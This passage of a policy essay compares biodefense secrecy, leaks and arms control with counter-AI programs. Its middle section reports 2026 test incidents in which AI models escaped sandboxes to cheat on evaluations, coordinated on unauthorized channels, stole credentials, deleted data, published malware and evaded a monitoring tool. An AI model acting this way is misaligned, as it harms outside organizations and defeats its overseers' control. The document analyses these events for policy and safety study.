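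Government inspectors missed the live spores in Dugway's samples for years. They visited only every two or three years and looked at buildings and written procedures, not at how Dugway produced the samples. A customer eventually found the spores. A classified program has few customers, so a similar mistake there could easily go unnoticed for longer.

The Pentagon was also slow to fix the problems. By March 2018 it said it had carried out 18 of the Army investigators' 35 recommendations. GAO found that the Pentagon had no way to measure whether the changes were working.

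### The hacking tools that leaked

The most costly case involved software, and the program behind it was for espionage, not defense. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it to build a hacking tool called EternalBlue. A former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", according to a Washington Post report quoted in emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”*. The NSA used the tool for years while the American military's own Windows computers had the same flaw.

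In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue and other NSA tools online. It remains unclear how the group got them. A research note from France's Gendarmerie nationale mentions alleged links to Russian intelligence. It also mentions Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in 2016 for keeping terabytes of the agency's data and code in his garage. No public evidence shows that the Shadow Brokers got the tools from Martin, so outsiders, an insider or both could have stolen them.

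Within a month, other people had used the flaw in a worldwide attack. The WannaCry attack of May 12, 2017, locked more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded payment to release them, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It disrupted at least a third of the hospital and other health trusts in England, although Britain's health service was not a specific target. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, cites an estimate of more than 19,000 canceled appointments. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening. In December the White House (2017) blamed North Korea.

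NotPetya followed in June. The Russian military aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to about 200,000 computers worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk alone spent roughly $300 million on its recovery. The White House put the total damage in the billions of dollars and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

American officials did not confirm that the NSA had made the leaked tool. Tom Bossert, a White House adviser, said that WannaCry was "not a tool developed by the NSA to hold ransom data" (Federal Times, *No fed systems affected in global malware attack*). This was true, but it did not answer the criticism from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who objected to governments collecting software flaws and then failing to protect them (Fortune, 2017).

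The NSA shared the fault with others. North Korea and Russia chose to launch the attacks, and Microsoft had already released a fix that many users had not installed. The British health organizations that WannaCry hit could have protected themselves with simple steps.

The NSA says it usually reports the flaws it finds, and Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites its director's figure of 91 percent. But that percentage is a poor measure of the danger, because an agency has the most reason to keep the flaws that are most useful for spying. EternalBlue was a single flaw, and disclosing most of the others did not protect Maersk from the attack that used it.

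EternalBlue is a better precedent for the more aggressive counter-AI programs than for defensive ones. The NSA's search for weaknesses in foreign networks and a program to exploit faults in Chinese military AI would both produce the same kind of secret, a flaw that others could exploit if it leaked. A leaked attack on AI models could do damage for longer because, unlike Windows users, users of those models might have no fix to install.

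### AI models that attacked real targets

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack so that they know what safeguards to add. This closely resembles biological threat assessment. The testers leave off some of the usual protections and have the model attack an imitation target to learn what a hostile user could do with it. In 2026, several models attacked real targets instead during these tests.

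These cases came from company tests, not state programs, and OpenAI's was the first to become public. On July 21 the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Fortune (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the intrusion. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the intrusion over several days on a message board nobody had authorized.

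The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

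The incidents caused real but limited damage. In the one Anthropic first considered the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials, got into a company's database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic could at first reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

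Anthropic at first called these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had explained away strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued the task despite the possible harm.

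The best evidence for this comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had looked better because it stopped once it realized that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it kept attacking.

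Newer models took severely harmful actions less often, but still took them. In one simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because a simulation may not predict what a model does on the real internet. It also found that one of its new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the tool to conclude that nothing was real.

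Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It searched another 481 million records and found nothing as bad. This is the company's account of its own product, but it has agreed to let METR investigate with wide access to records and staff. The September revision also supports the company's credibility, because the new explanation was more embarrassing than the old one.

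Other companies had similar accidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's admission on August 5 and traced the hack to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's cases. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* says the model was Muse Spark and the testing company was again Irregular. Meta has promised a full account. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a news item saying that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Much less is public about the damage in the Meta and Google cases than in Anthropic's.

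Irregular's role in so many of the incidents resembles that of Dugway, the only Pentagon laboratory that produced and shipped such germs to outsiders on a large scale. When many organizations depend on one supplier, a single mistake by that supplier can affect them all. The companies should still have checked for themselves. Anthropic conceded that it could have tested the internet connections beforehand and read the records sooner.

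At least one case came from a government test, though the testers were evaluating safety and not trying to defeat a rival's AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so misconfiguration was not the explanation.

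The tests also harmed outsiders, which none of the secret germ projects of 1997 to 2001 is known to have done. The CIA's bomb and the Pentagon's small germ factory used harmless substitutes. A hacking test has no perfect harmless substitute, because the skill that lets a model break into an imitation company works just as well on a real one. The test's safety depends on keeping the model off the internet, and on the model stopping if that fails.

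### Spying on AI laboratories

A foreign spy could copy a frontier model without waiting for an accident. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The officials were in a position to know, but their general warning is weaker evidence than a documented theft would be.

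One documented case is much smaller. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a digital key for using publicly available models and run up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. It did not identify the attackers, and stealing a key to use public models for free looks more like ordinary crime than espionage.

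METR's experience shows that outside review can also create a security risk. Its agreement with Anthropic lets the company's employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. This access makes the review far more useful, but it also gives spies another target, and a small research organization may be easier to infiltrate than a large company. A government that brought in independent reviewers for its counter-AI programs, as Tucker wanted for biodefense, would have to protect those reviewers from spies too.

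### Could any of this become a catastrophe?

None of these cases came close to killing thousands of people. One reason is that anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the letters and the Dugway samples could hurt only people who came into contact with the spores. But a careless worker who caught a contagious germ could accidentally start an epidemic, and a malicious worker could start one with very little material.

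Biodefense could most plausibly cause a catastrophe through research that makes contagious germs more dangerous, if those germs escaped by accident or an insider released them. No defensive program is known to have caused such a catastrophe. The Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979 killed many more people than the anthrax letters, but it came from a Soviet weapons program.

The 2026 AI accidents were limited in ways that future ones may not be. The models in Anthropic's tests worked alone and kept to their exercises, and automatic security checks removed the malicious package from the public repository. OpenAI's agents are a more worrying precedent because they worked together and found their own way out. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that a future model with greater abilities or less oversight could compromise critical infrastructure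 or financial systems. That is plausible, though it would take much more than a faulty internet setting to get from 15 infected systems to a national power failure.

A state program could add a danger that the companies did not face. Its testers would want realistic imitations of a rival's networks, and a model that escaped might search for the real ones. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it was an accident. Anthropic could telephone its victims and apologize, but an intelligence agency would probably find that harder, and its victims might not believe it.

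Theft has already caused worldwide damage in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, although most of the recorded harm was financial. A stolen frontier model could be worse, because the thief could make any number of copies and remove the safeguards, and the developer's updates would not reach those copies. An insider could steal the model with much less effort than a foreign hacker.

Running a large model at scale still takes a lot of computing power, which a lone insider would not have but a government would. China would also gain less from a stolen American model if it is six months or less behind. Terrorists or criminals could gain much more, since they have no frontier laboratory of their own.

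## Where does the comparison break down?

Biodefense and counter-AI work differ in several large ways, each of which weakens the comparison in some respect, though usually less than it first appears. Anyone can copy a software fix at almost no cost, while doctors have to vaccinate people one at a time. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and rivals can learn a lot from commercial products. AI ability is also too general to ban as one might ban anthrax, and no treaty forbids military AI.

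### Repairs that anyone can copy

The best evidence that AI can help defenders repair software on a large scale comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of large American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws these companies disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The American companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese ones, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

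Publishing so many flaws apparently didn't help attackers, even though they read the same notices. The share of the companies' published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, in large part because the total more than doubled while the number exploited did not change. The lower share therefore doesn't show that attackers found fewer ways in. Mosk also could not tell whether users installed the fixes.

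Meanwhile, Chinese companies such as Huawei had to search their own code with weaker models. On a test of writing working attacks, Mythos scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how vulnerable a country would be if its enemies attacked with frontier models that its own defenders could not use because of high prices or another state's export decision.

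The search for flaws also creates a temporary danger. Within a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most not yet public, and a list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so its government can learn of some before a fix exists. Still, this danger shrinks with every repair, whereas a germ in a freezer can remain dangerous for decades. That difference holds for ordinary software but is much smaller for flaws in AI models, which engineers often cannot fix.

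### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease and cost of attacking and defending. States that can protect themselves cheaply have less reason to fear a rival's weapons or to strike first, so a balance that favors defenders eases the security dilemma.

Maschmeyer (2026) argues in *Deception and Detection* that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because it is good at spotting unusual patterns, which defenders have to do, and bad at deceiving people and systems in inventive ways, which attackers have to do. Maschmeyer added in Lawfare that no state had yet used AI to do anything in a cyberattack that was previously impossible.

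Mythos appeared a few months after the journal article. In British government tests, according to Mosk, it became the first model to carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, so the test is little evidence about deception. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calls for more tests against active defenders, because the simpler ones are now too easy for AI. The testing accidents of 2026, which some victims did not notice, are only modest evidence against Maschmeyer, because those victims may have had weak defenses.

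The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to benefit from AI first. AI can help them find flaws, write attacks and trick employees faster, and an attacker needs only one success. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and change systems that people are using, and this work is harder to speed up. In the long run, defenders may benefit more because they can see all of their own networks and could have AI check them continuously. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also expects attackers to have an opening while defenders are slow to adopt AI, and attributes part of the delay to bureaucracy.

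How long that opening lasts depends partly on decisions people have yet to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to access to models, research funding and standards for deployment. Power companies, for example, need to know that an AI defense is reliable before they adopt it, but an attacker can use a tool that often fails. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) adds how easily users can modify a model and how its developer releases it. Glasswing gave defenders a head start because Anthropic chose to withhold the model from everyone else, but another company could release a similar model to everybody at once. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers but calls this "far from guaranteed".

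The balance may be different again on a battlefield. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat cyber conflict as one of four military contests that AI could change, along with quantity against quality, hiding against finding, and centralized against decentralized command. Decoys like those in the PLA exercise help whichever side is hiding. In a war over Taiwan, that could be the island's defenders or the invaders, so better counter-AI won't necessarily favor the country under attack.

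### Companies, and a skill nobody ordered

No government ordered Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic did not train it specifically to find software flaws. The skill emerged as the model became better at reasoning about code and working on its own. The criticism that defensive programs create dangerous capabilities therefore applies mainly to what a state adds to the models that companies are building anyway.

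But private development gives rivals more to misread. Kreps and colleagues warn that a company's mistake could cause an escalation that no government intended. Glasswing shows how easily a foreign official could mistake a company's decision for a government's. Anthropic used rules it had already adopted to decide who got the model, but the effect resembled an export control. American companies were repairing their software with a tool that Chinese companies could not get, while the NSA used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A Chinese official who remembered that Biopreparat had posed as a pharmaceutical business might doubt that Anthropic was acting independently of the government.

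Because the skill is general, there is also no separate weapon to ban. A government can destroy its anthrax and keep its vaccine factories, but it would struggle to remove a model's ability to attack software without making the model worse at repairing it. The Chinese general's charge that the United States had a "latent capability" for germ warfare was exaggerated, but any country with a frontier model would have a latent capability for cyberattacks.

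The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs based on their purpose rather than a list, so AI differs less from biology here than it seems to. A similar rule makes sense for a tool built to disable one country's power grid, even if it makes little sense for a general model. But purpose would be even harder to check for AI than it was in biology.

### No ban to break

AI has no equivalent of the BWC for an American counter-AI program to violate, so the legal argument over Clear Vision has no counterpart. The lack of a ban or taboo can also make states more open. PLA officers write freely about deceiving enemy AI, whereas Soviet officials had to deny that their germ program existed. Ordinary military secrecy is also less suspicious when a state has made no promise that it might be breaking.

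Leaks and accidents are dangerous whether or not a weapon is banned. EternalBlue was not banned, and it still helped to disrupt hospitals after it leaked. The absence of rules for military AI may also make the security dilemma worse. BWC members had at least agreed that germ weapons were unacceptable, and they had a yearly form for declaring their work, even if they filled it in incompletely. A government worried about a rival's military AI has no agreed limit to cite and should expect the rival to use what it builds.

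### What commercial releases reveal

American officials asked Russia for a sample of its modified anthrax and never got one, but they can download many Chinese AI models as soon as the developers release them. Mosk reports that British government testers found that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Nobody had such a precise comparison of American and Soviet germ weapons during the Cold War.

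China can learn about American forces in a similar way. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that adversaries can learn from the publicly released models that the Pentagon's systems depend on, without breaking into the systems themselves. Studying these models should reduce guesswork, but it also makes the Pentagon's systems easier to copy or defeat.

Commercial products reveal only what companies choose to release. Glasswing's partners used Mythos for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, and Anthropic then kept that version from the general public. Kreps and colleagues point out that, unlike missiles, code is easy to copy, hide or disclose selectively. The one public clue was that the number of flaws the Glasswing companies disclosed nearly doubled in March, the month before the announcement. An analyst in Beijing tracking those disclosures could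 have noticed that something had changed, but could not have identified what it was.

Even a thorough test of a commercial model would not show what an army had built with it. Analysts would still need spies, captured equipment or observed exercises to find that out, as they did with germ weapons.

### The case for building anyway

Restraint protects a country only if its rival is restrained too, and the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its germ program after signing a treaty banning such programs. A state that gave up counter-AI work in return for a similar promise could have even more trouble detecting cheating than Western governments did, because software is easier to hide than a germ factory.

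An untested defense may also fail when soldiers need it. In the PLA exercise, the losing side learned without casualties that decoys could fool its targeting software. A country that refused to let its testers attack its own equipment might first learn of such a weakness in a war. Planners also cannot wait for complete information about the enemy, because the defense might not be ready for the first battle.

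*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar argument about computer networks. Tools that look for flaws are poor at predicting how an attacker will use those flaws, and people work too slowly to keep up with AI attackers. An enemy who runs a copy of a model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Defenders therefore need AI that can attack, so that they can practice against it.

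Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, that what American scientists could achieve was once a good guide to what foreign scientists might achieve, but that AI may now find weapons or weaknesses people would not think of. They estimate that, for a few hundred dollars, AI agents could produce and test a thousand new algorithms for a mathematical problem important in code-breaking. A rival would need only one success and would keep it secret. They want the United States to search on a large scale too, because "Without trying ourselves it is not possible to know".

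This is a serious answer to the charge of mirror-imaging, since it replaces experts' guesses with experiments. But the experiments would show only what American AI can find on problems Americans choose, and a Chinese program might choose others. They would also have the problem that Tucker criticized in biodefense, where a country that runs a successful "what-if" study creates something new and dangerous. Generous and colleagues admit that preparing a wide range of attacks could lead to a destabilizing arms race.

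Researchers who build AI hacking agents usually say they want to prepare defenders, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). They often add that their prototypes do not work well enough for criminals to use, but that reassurance weakens as the underlying models improve.

The case for building is convincing for tests of a country's own equipment and for countermeasures against systems that a rival has visibly built, but it is much weaker for collecting attacks on everything a rival might build someday. The Soviet record shows that a rival may cheat, but the United States had no germ arsenal for the last two decades of the Cold War and suffered no known harm as a result. Its nuclear weapons presumably helped deter attacks, but the threat to use them is less believable as a response to ordinary cyberattacks.

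### Riding out the arrival of AGI

The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, is more limited. Its goal is for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, which Frelinger and Mueller expect to change quickly.

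The emphasis on resilience draws on the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who favors a similar approach, explains that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. A rival would likewise have less reason to sabotage an AI industry that could survive the attack.

Much of this would be hard to mistake for preparation to attack. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience is worth having even without an enemy, because a country that copes well with AI accidents could eventually gain more from the technology than the country that built the most advanced system first. China could take the same precautions without making Americans less safe.

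Hiding and dispersing data centers, which Mazarr also suggests, would be easier to misread, for the same reason as the secret, hardened AI projects that Wildeford and Delaney describe. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, criticizes the Rideout paper for mirror-imaging because the paper assumes Chinese leaders would see such protection as defensive. The review is a weak source, but its objection is sound, because Americans would probably be suspicious if China began hiding its data centers.

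The countermeasures would alarm a rival most. A tool that blinds Chinese targeting software could help defend Taiwan or clear the way for an American strike, and Chinese commanders would have to plan for both. Resilience could add to their fear, because a country that can absorb retaliation and disable its rival's forces is better placed to attack first. Mazarr would pair resilience with a formal American commitment not to attack China's AI development. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but a commitment would at least give Chinese officials something to compare with American behavior.

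### A digital immune system

Nouri proposes placing defensive AI inside power grids, laboratories and other important systems. Each model would learn the system's normal activity and train on examples of attacks. It would flag anything unusual and begin to contain it before people noticed a problem. On a power grid, it might detect an unusual voltage change before equipment failed. At a company that makes DNA to order, it could stop a request that resembled part of a dangerous germ's DNA. Banks already use simpler systems of this kind to catch fraud.

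A foreign government has little reason to fear a detector in an American substation. Nouri's phrase "AI that can fight back" is more alarming than most of the proposal. But a large collection of attack patterns could help someone design new attacks, and a system allowed to pursue intruders might follow them into a foreign network. Limiting the system to its owner's machines would keep it defensive, though a rival would struggle to confirm that limit from outside.

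The system could also harm the people it was supposed to protect. The National Academies point out that generative AI offers no clear guarantees about its behavior. A defensive model that mistook a normal change for an attack might shut down a healthy power station. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that attackers can also manipulate AI defenses, for example through misleading instructions in the material those defenses process. An intruder who took control of such a defense would gain its authority over critical equipment. Nouri recognizes part of this danger and wants strict testing and protection against tampering.

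### What survives the differences

People compare AI to nuclear weapons more often than to germs, and scholars have already debated the limits of the nuclear comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison raise several of the same differences, including AI's many uses, the difficulty of detecting it and the role of private companies. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, for instance by helping researchers see why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

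Neither the comparison with germs nor the one with nuclear weapons is good enough to settle AI policy by itself. Germs are the closer match in some ways, since people can copy and hide both germs and software, and civilian researchers need both. Nuclear weapons are closer in another way because advanced AI depends on scarce chips, which several of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling much as governments control the material for nuclear bombs.

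Nuclear history supports the biodefense critics on secrecy. Ord found that Soviet spies had undermined the Manhattan Project's security, and argued that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate even under protection as strict as Los Alamos had. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that secrecy can damage decision-making and the trust needed for cooperation. If anything, leaks are more likely in AI because private companies are so prominent. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites RAND experts who thought leading AI companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers.

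The security dilemma also carries over to AI, because it requires only that states cannot tell defensive work from preparation to attack. AI's generality makes the two harder to distinguish. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase danger by encouraging countries to deploy immature systems sooner. Counter-AI work could likewise increase danger if commanders trusted their new protection enough to use AI for riskier tasks.

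The risk of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, differs more between the two fields. American planners can test many Chinese models, so they have less excuse for guessing what Chinese AI can do. But they still have to judge what China intends to do with it, and the Allies misjudged Germany's intentions for its germ program.

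## What did arms control achieve over biodefense, and what could carry over to AI?

Members of the BWC have never agreed on a way to check what happens inside one another's biodefense laboratories. They exchange yearly reports that nobody verifies. In the 1990s three governments tried visiting each other's sites, and a much larger group spent years negotiating an inspection system, but both efforts collapsed.

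Even so, germ weapons have spread less than many people feared fifty years ago. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, gives the BWC a major part of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He may be right, but the treaty's share is hard to measure. Germ weapons are also unpredictable in battle, and some of the states best able to build them have nuclear weapons instead.

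### The yearly reports

At a review conference in 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicions about one another's work. These confidence-building measures at first covered four subjects, including disease outbreaks and laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. In 1991 members added national biodefense programs, past weapons work and vaccine factories. They revised the forms again in 2011, and each year's report is due by April 15, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025), a paper from the treaty's tiny secretariat.

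A government should report the aims of its national biodefense program, the main lines of research, the funding and the use of contractors. For each main facility, it should give the location, laboratory space, staff numbers, policy on publishing results and a general description of the germs and toxins studied there. A foreign analyst who compared several years of these reports might notice that a laboratory had doubled its staff or stopped publishing, but would still not know what any particular experiment was for.

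Participation was poor for a long time. From 1987 to 1995, only 70 of the 139 members sent any reports, and only 11 took part every year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*. The yearly total did not reach 100 until 2023, when 106 members reported. CBW Events (2025) put the 2024 total at 113, a record. The secretariat had received 108 reports by September 12, 2025, so 2025 probably set a new record. But even in 2024, about 75 of the treaty's 189 members sent nothing.

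The reports that do arrive get little scrutiny. Governments have a political but not a legal duty to send them, and the secretariat, which was to grow to four people under a 2022 decision, collects them without checking them. Outsiders can read a report only if the government that wrote it agrees, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list this restricted access among the system's main weaknesses, along with low participation, a lack of analysis and doubts about whether the reports are complete.

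Those doubts are reasonable, since the United States left three secret projects out of its reports. But the reports were still useful, because when newspapers exposed the projects, foreign officials could compare the stories with what the United States had declared, and the omissions embarrassed it. A written declaration makes it riskier for a government to hide something, even if nobody can check the declaration at the time.

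### Two attempts at inspection

In September 1992, months after President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open biological sites to one another's experts. They started with civilian sites and left military ones for later. Western experts visited former Biopreparat plants in 1993. Russian experts then toured sites in the two Western countries, including an Indiana plant, later taken over by Pfizer, that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make germ weapons.

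The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. A decade later, according to Tucker, Western scientists still could not enter the Russian defense ministry's biodefense laboratories.

Russia had insisted on equal access, although it was the only one of the three countries that had just admitted to a huge illegal program. Equal access was probably unavoidable, because few states will accept inspections that apply only to them. But it meant that an American company had to receive foreign inspectors because of the Soviet program. A suspicious Russian could also have mistaken the old Indiana plant for a reserve weapons factory, which some of Biopreparat's plants really were.

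The inspection protocol was much more ambitious. In 1992 and 1993 a panel of government experts studied whether anyone could check compliance with the BWC, and concluded that declarations combined with visits could increase confidence and deter cheating. In September 1994 members set up a negotiating group, which began bargaining over a text in July 1997. Its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise in April 2001.

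Under Tóth's text, members would have had to declare the biodefense and biotechnology sites that were easiest to convert to weapons work. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random to check the declarations. If a declaration raised questions, governments could have held consultations, possibly followed by a visit. A member that suspected a violation could have requested a short-notice investigation, including at an undeclared site.

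The new Bush administration found 37 serious problems with Tóth's text. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats while giving a false sense of security, would burden drug and biotechnology companies, and could expose biodefense secrets such as classified threat assessments. Most other delegations had been willing to keep negotiating from the text and thought it struck a reasonable balance between inspection and secrecy.

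Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, because inspectors may learn a great deal from an honest laboratory that admits them and still miss a hidden one. The complaint that inspections would expose secrets looks worse in hindsight. The United States withdrew on July 25, 2001 (Tucker's 2004 article puts the decision in August), and about six weeks later the New York Times revealed some of those secrets.

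The protocol might not have exposed those projects. Random visits would have covered only declared sites, and another government would have needed some reason to demand an investigation of a small building in the Nevada desert. But American officials would have had to decide whether to leave the projects out of a legally binding declaration. That is harder than leaving them out of a voluntary form, and it might have brought in the State Department's lawyers earlier.

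At the treaty's review conference that November, Bolton declared the protocol "dead" and offered nine voluntary measures instead. One would have required members to admit United Nations investigators after a suspected germ attack or a suspicious outbreak. It would not have covered sites where a state might be developing weapons, so biodefense laboratories would have stayed closed to investigators. On the last day the United States insisted on ending the negotiating group's mandate, and Tóth suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing completely.

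### The talks in Geneva

BWC members began discussing verification again in 2023, in a working group that decides everything by consensus, and progress has been slow. By February 2026 they broadly agreed that the next step was for the 2027 review conference to set up another group to study compliance and verification.

Delegations disagreed about what the new group should study. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes an American proposal to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. Many other delegations wanted verification to apply more widely, and some wanted it to cover the duty to share peaceful biology. They also argued over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", because some thought no voluntary system could work.

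In August the working group's chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, announced that delegates had formally agreed on 90.6 percent of the draft report. That figure overstates the progress, because delegates agreed to each passage on the assumption that they would later agree to the whole. If they don't, nobody has to honor the passages. On the first day of the session some had refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal meetings. Iran and Russia had raised objections at several recent sessions, and the United States opposed some passages too.

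The session ended on August 21 with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Washington nonprofit NTI, reported progress on a proposed body to follow new science, but deep disagreement over export controls on biological materials and technology. By its count, five negotiating days were left. As of December 5, 2026, none of them had taken place, and the final session was due to open on December 7.

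Delegates also disagreed about changing the yearly reports. Russia wanted the group to consider its proposal that states declare military laboratories overseas. Such laboratories are a sensible subject for a declaration, but Russia also has a political interest in the proposal. It has accused the United States of running a weapons program through laboratories in Ukraine, and in 2022 the UN Security Council declined to open the investigation Russia wanted.

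### What could an AI inspector measure?

Nuclear inspectors had physical things to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 1987 treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by detecting neutrons from the warheads, which differed between the two, and experts on both sides could accept the reading. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, see nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are trying to read a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

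Even the owner of a military model may not know how it would behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which five language models acted as national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. A government could therefore promise restraint in good faith and then deploy a system that escalates a crisis.

They use the BWC mainly as a warning. Formal verification has been politically impossible in biology because many governments and companies work in the field, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has civilian uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly. A government that wanted to inspect a PLA laboratory would also face the demand Russia made in the 1990s for equal access, and China might reasonably ask to inspect the American companies whose models the Pentagon uses.

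Their most concrete idea is to monitor computing power, which is measurable. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this before any treaty relies on it. If they are right, governments could agree on limits and install tamper-resistant monitoring equipment.

A limit on computing power might help with fears of a race to superintelligence, which would take enormous data centers. It would do much less to restrain counter-AI programs, because targeting software needs fairly little computing power and a method of fooling it may need even less. A limit high enough to allow ordinary military computing would leave almost all of this work unrestricted.

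Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for agreed limits and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime. They take this idea from Horowitz and colleagues, who wanted the leading AI countries to be more open about military research. The recommendation is realistic, but the BWC experience suggests that many states would ignore a voluntary reporting form and that those with the most to hide would fill it in selectively.

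### The Paris Call

The newest international agreement on AI safety, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, doesn't mention military programs. Six governments and ten companies signed it on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. A Dutch version published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

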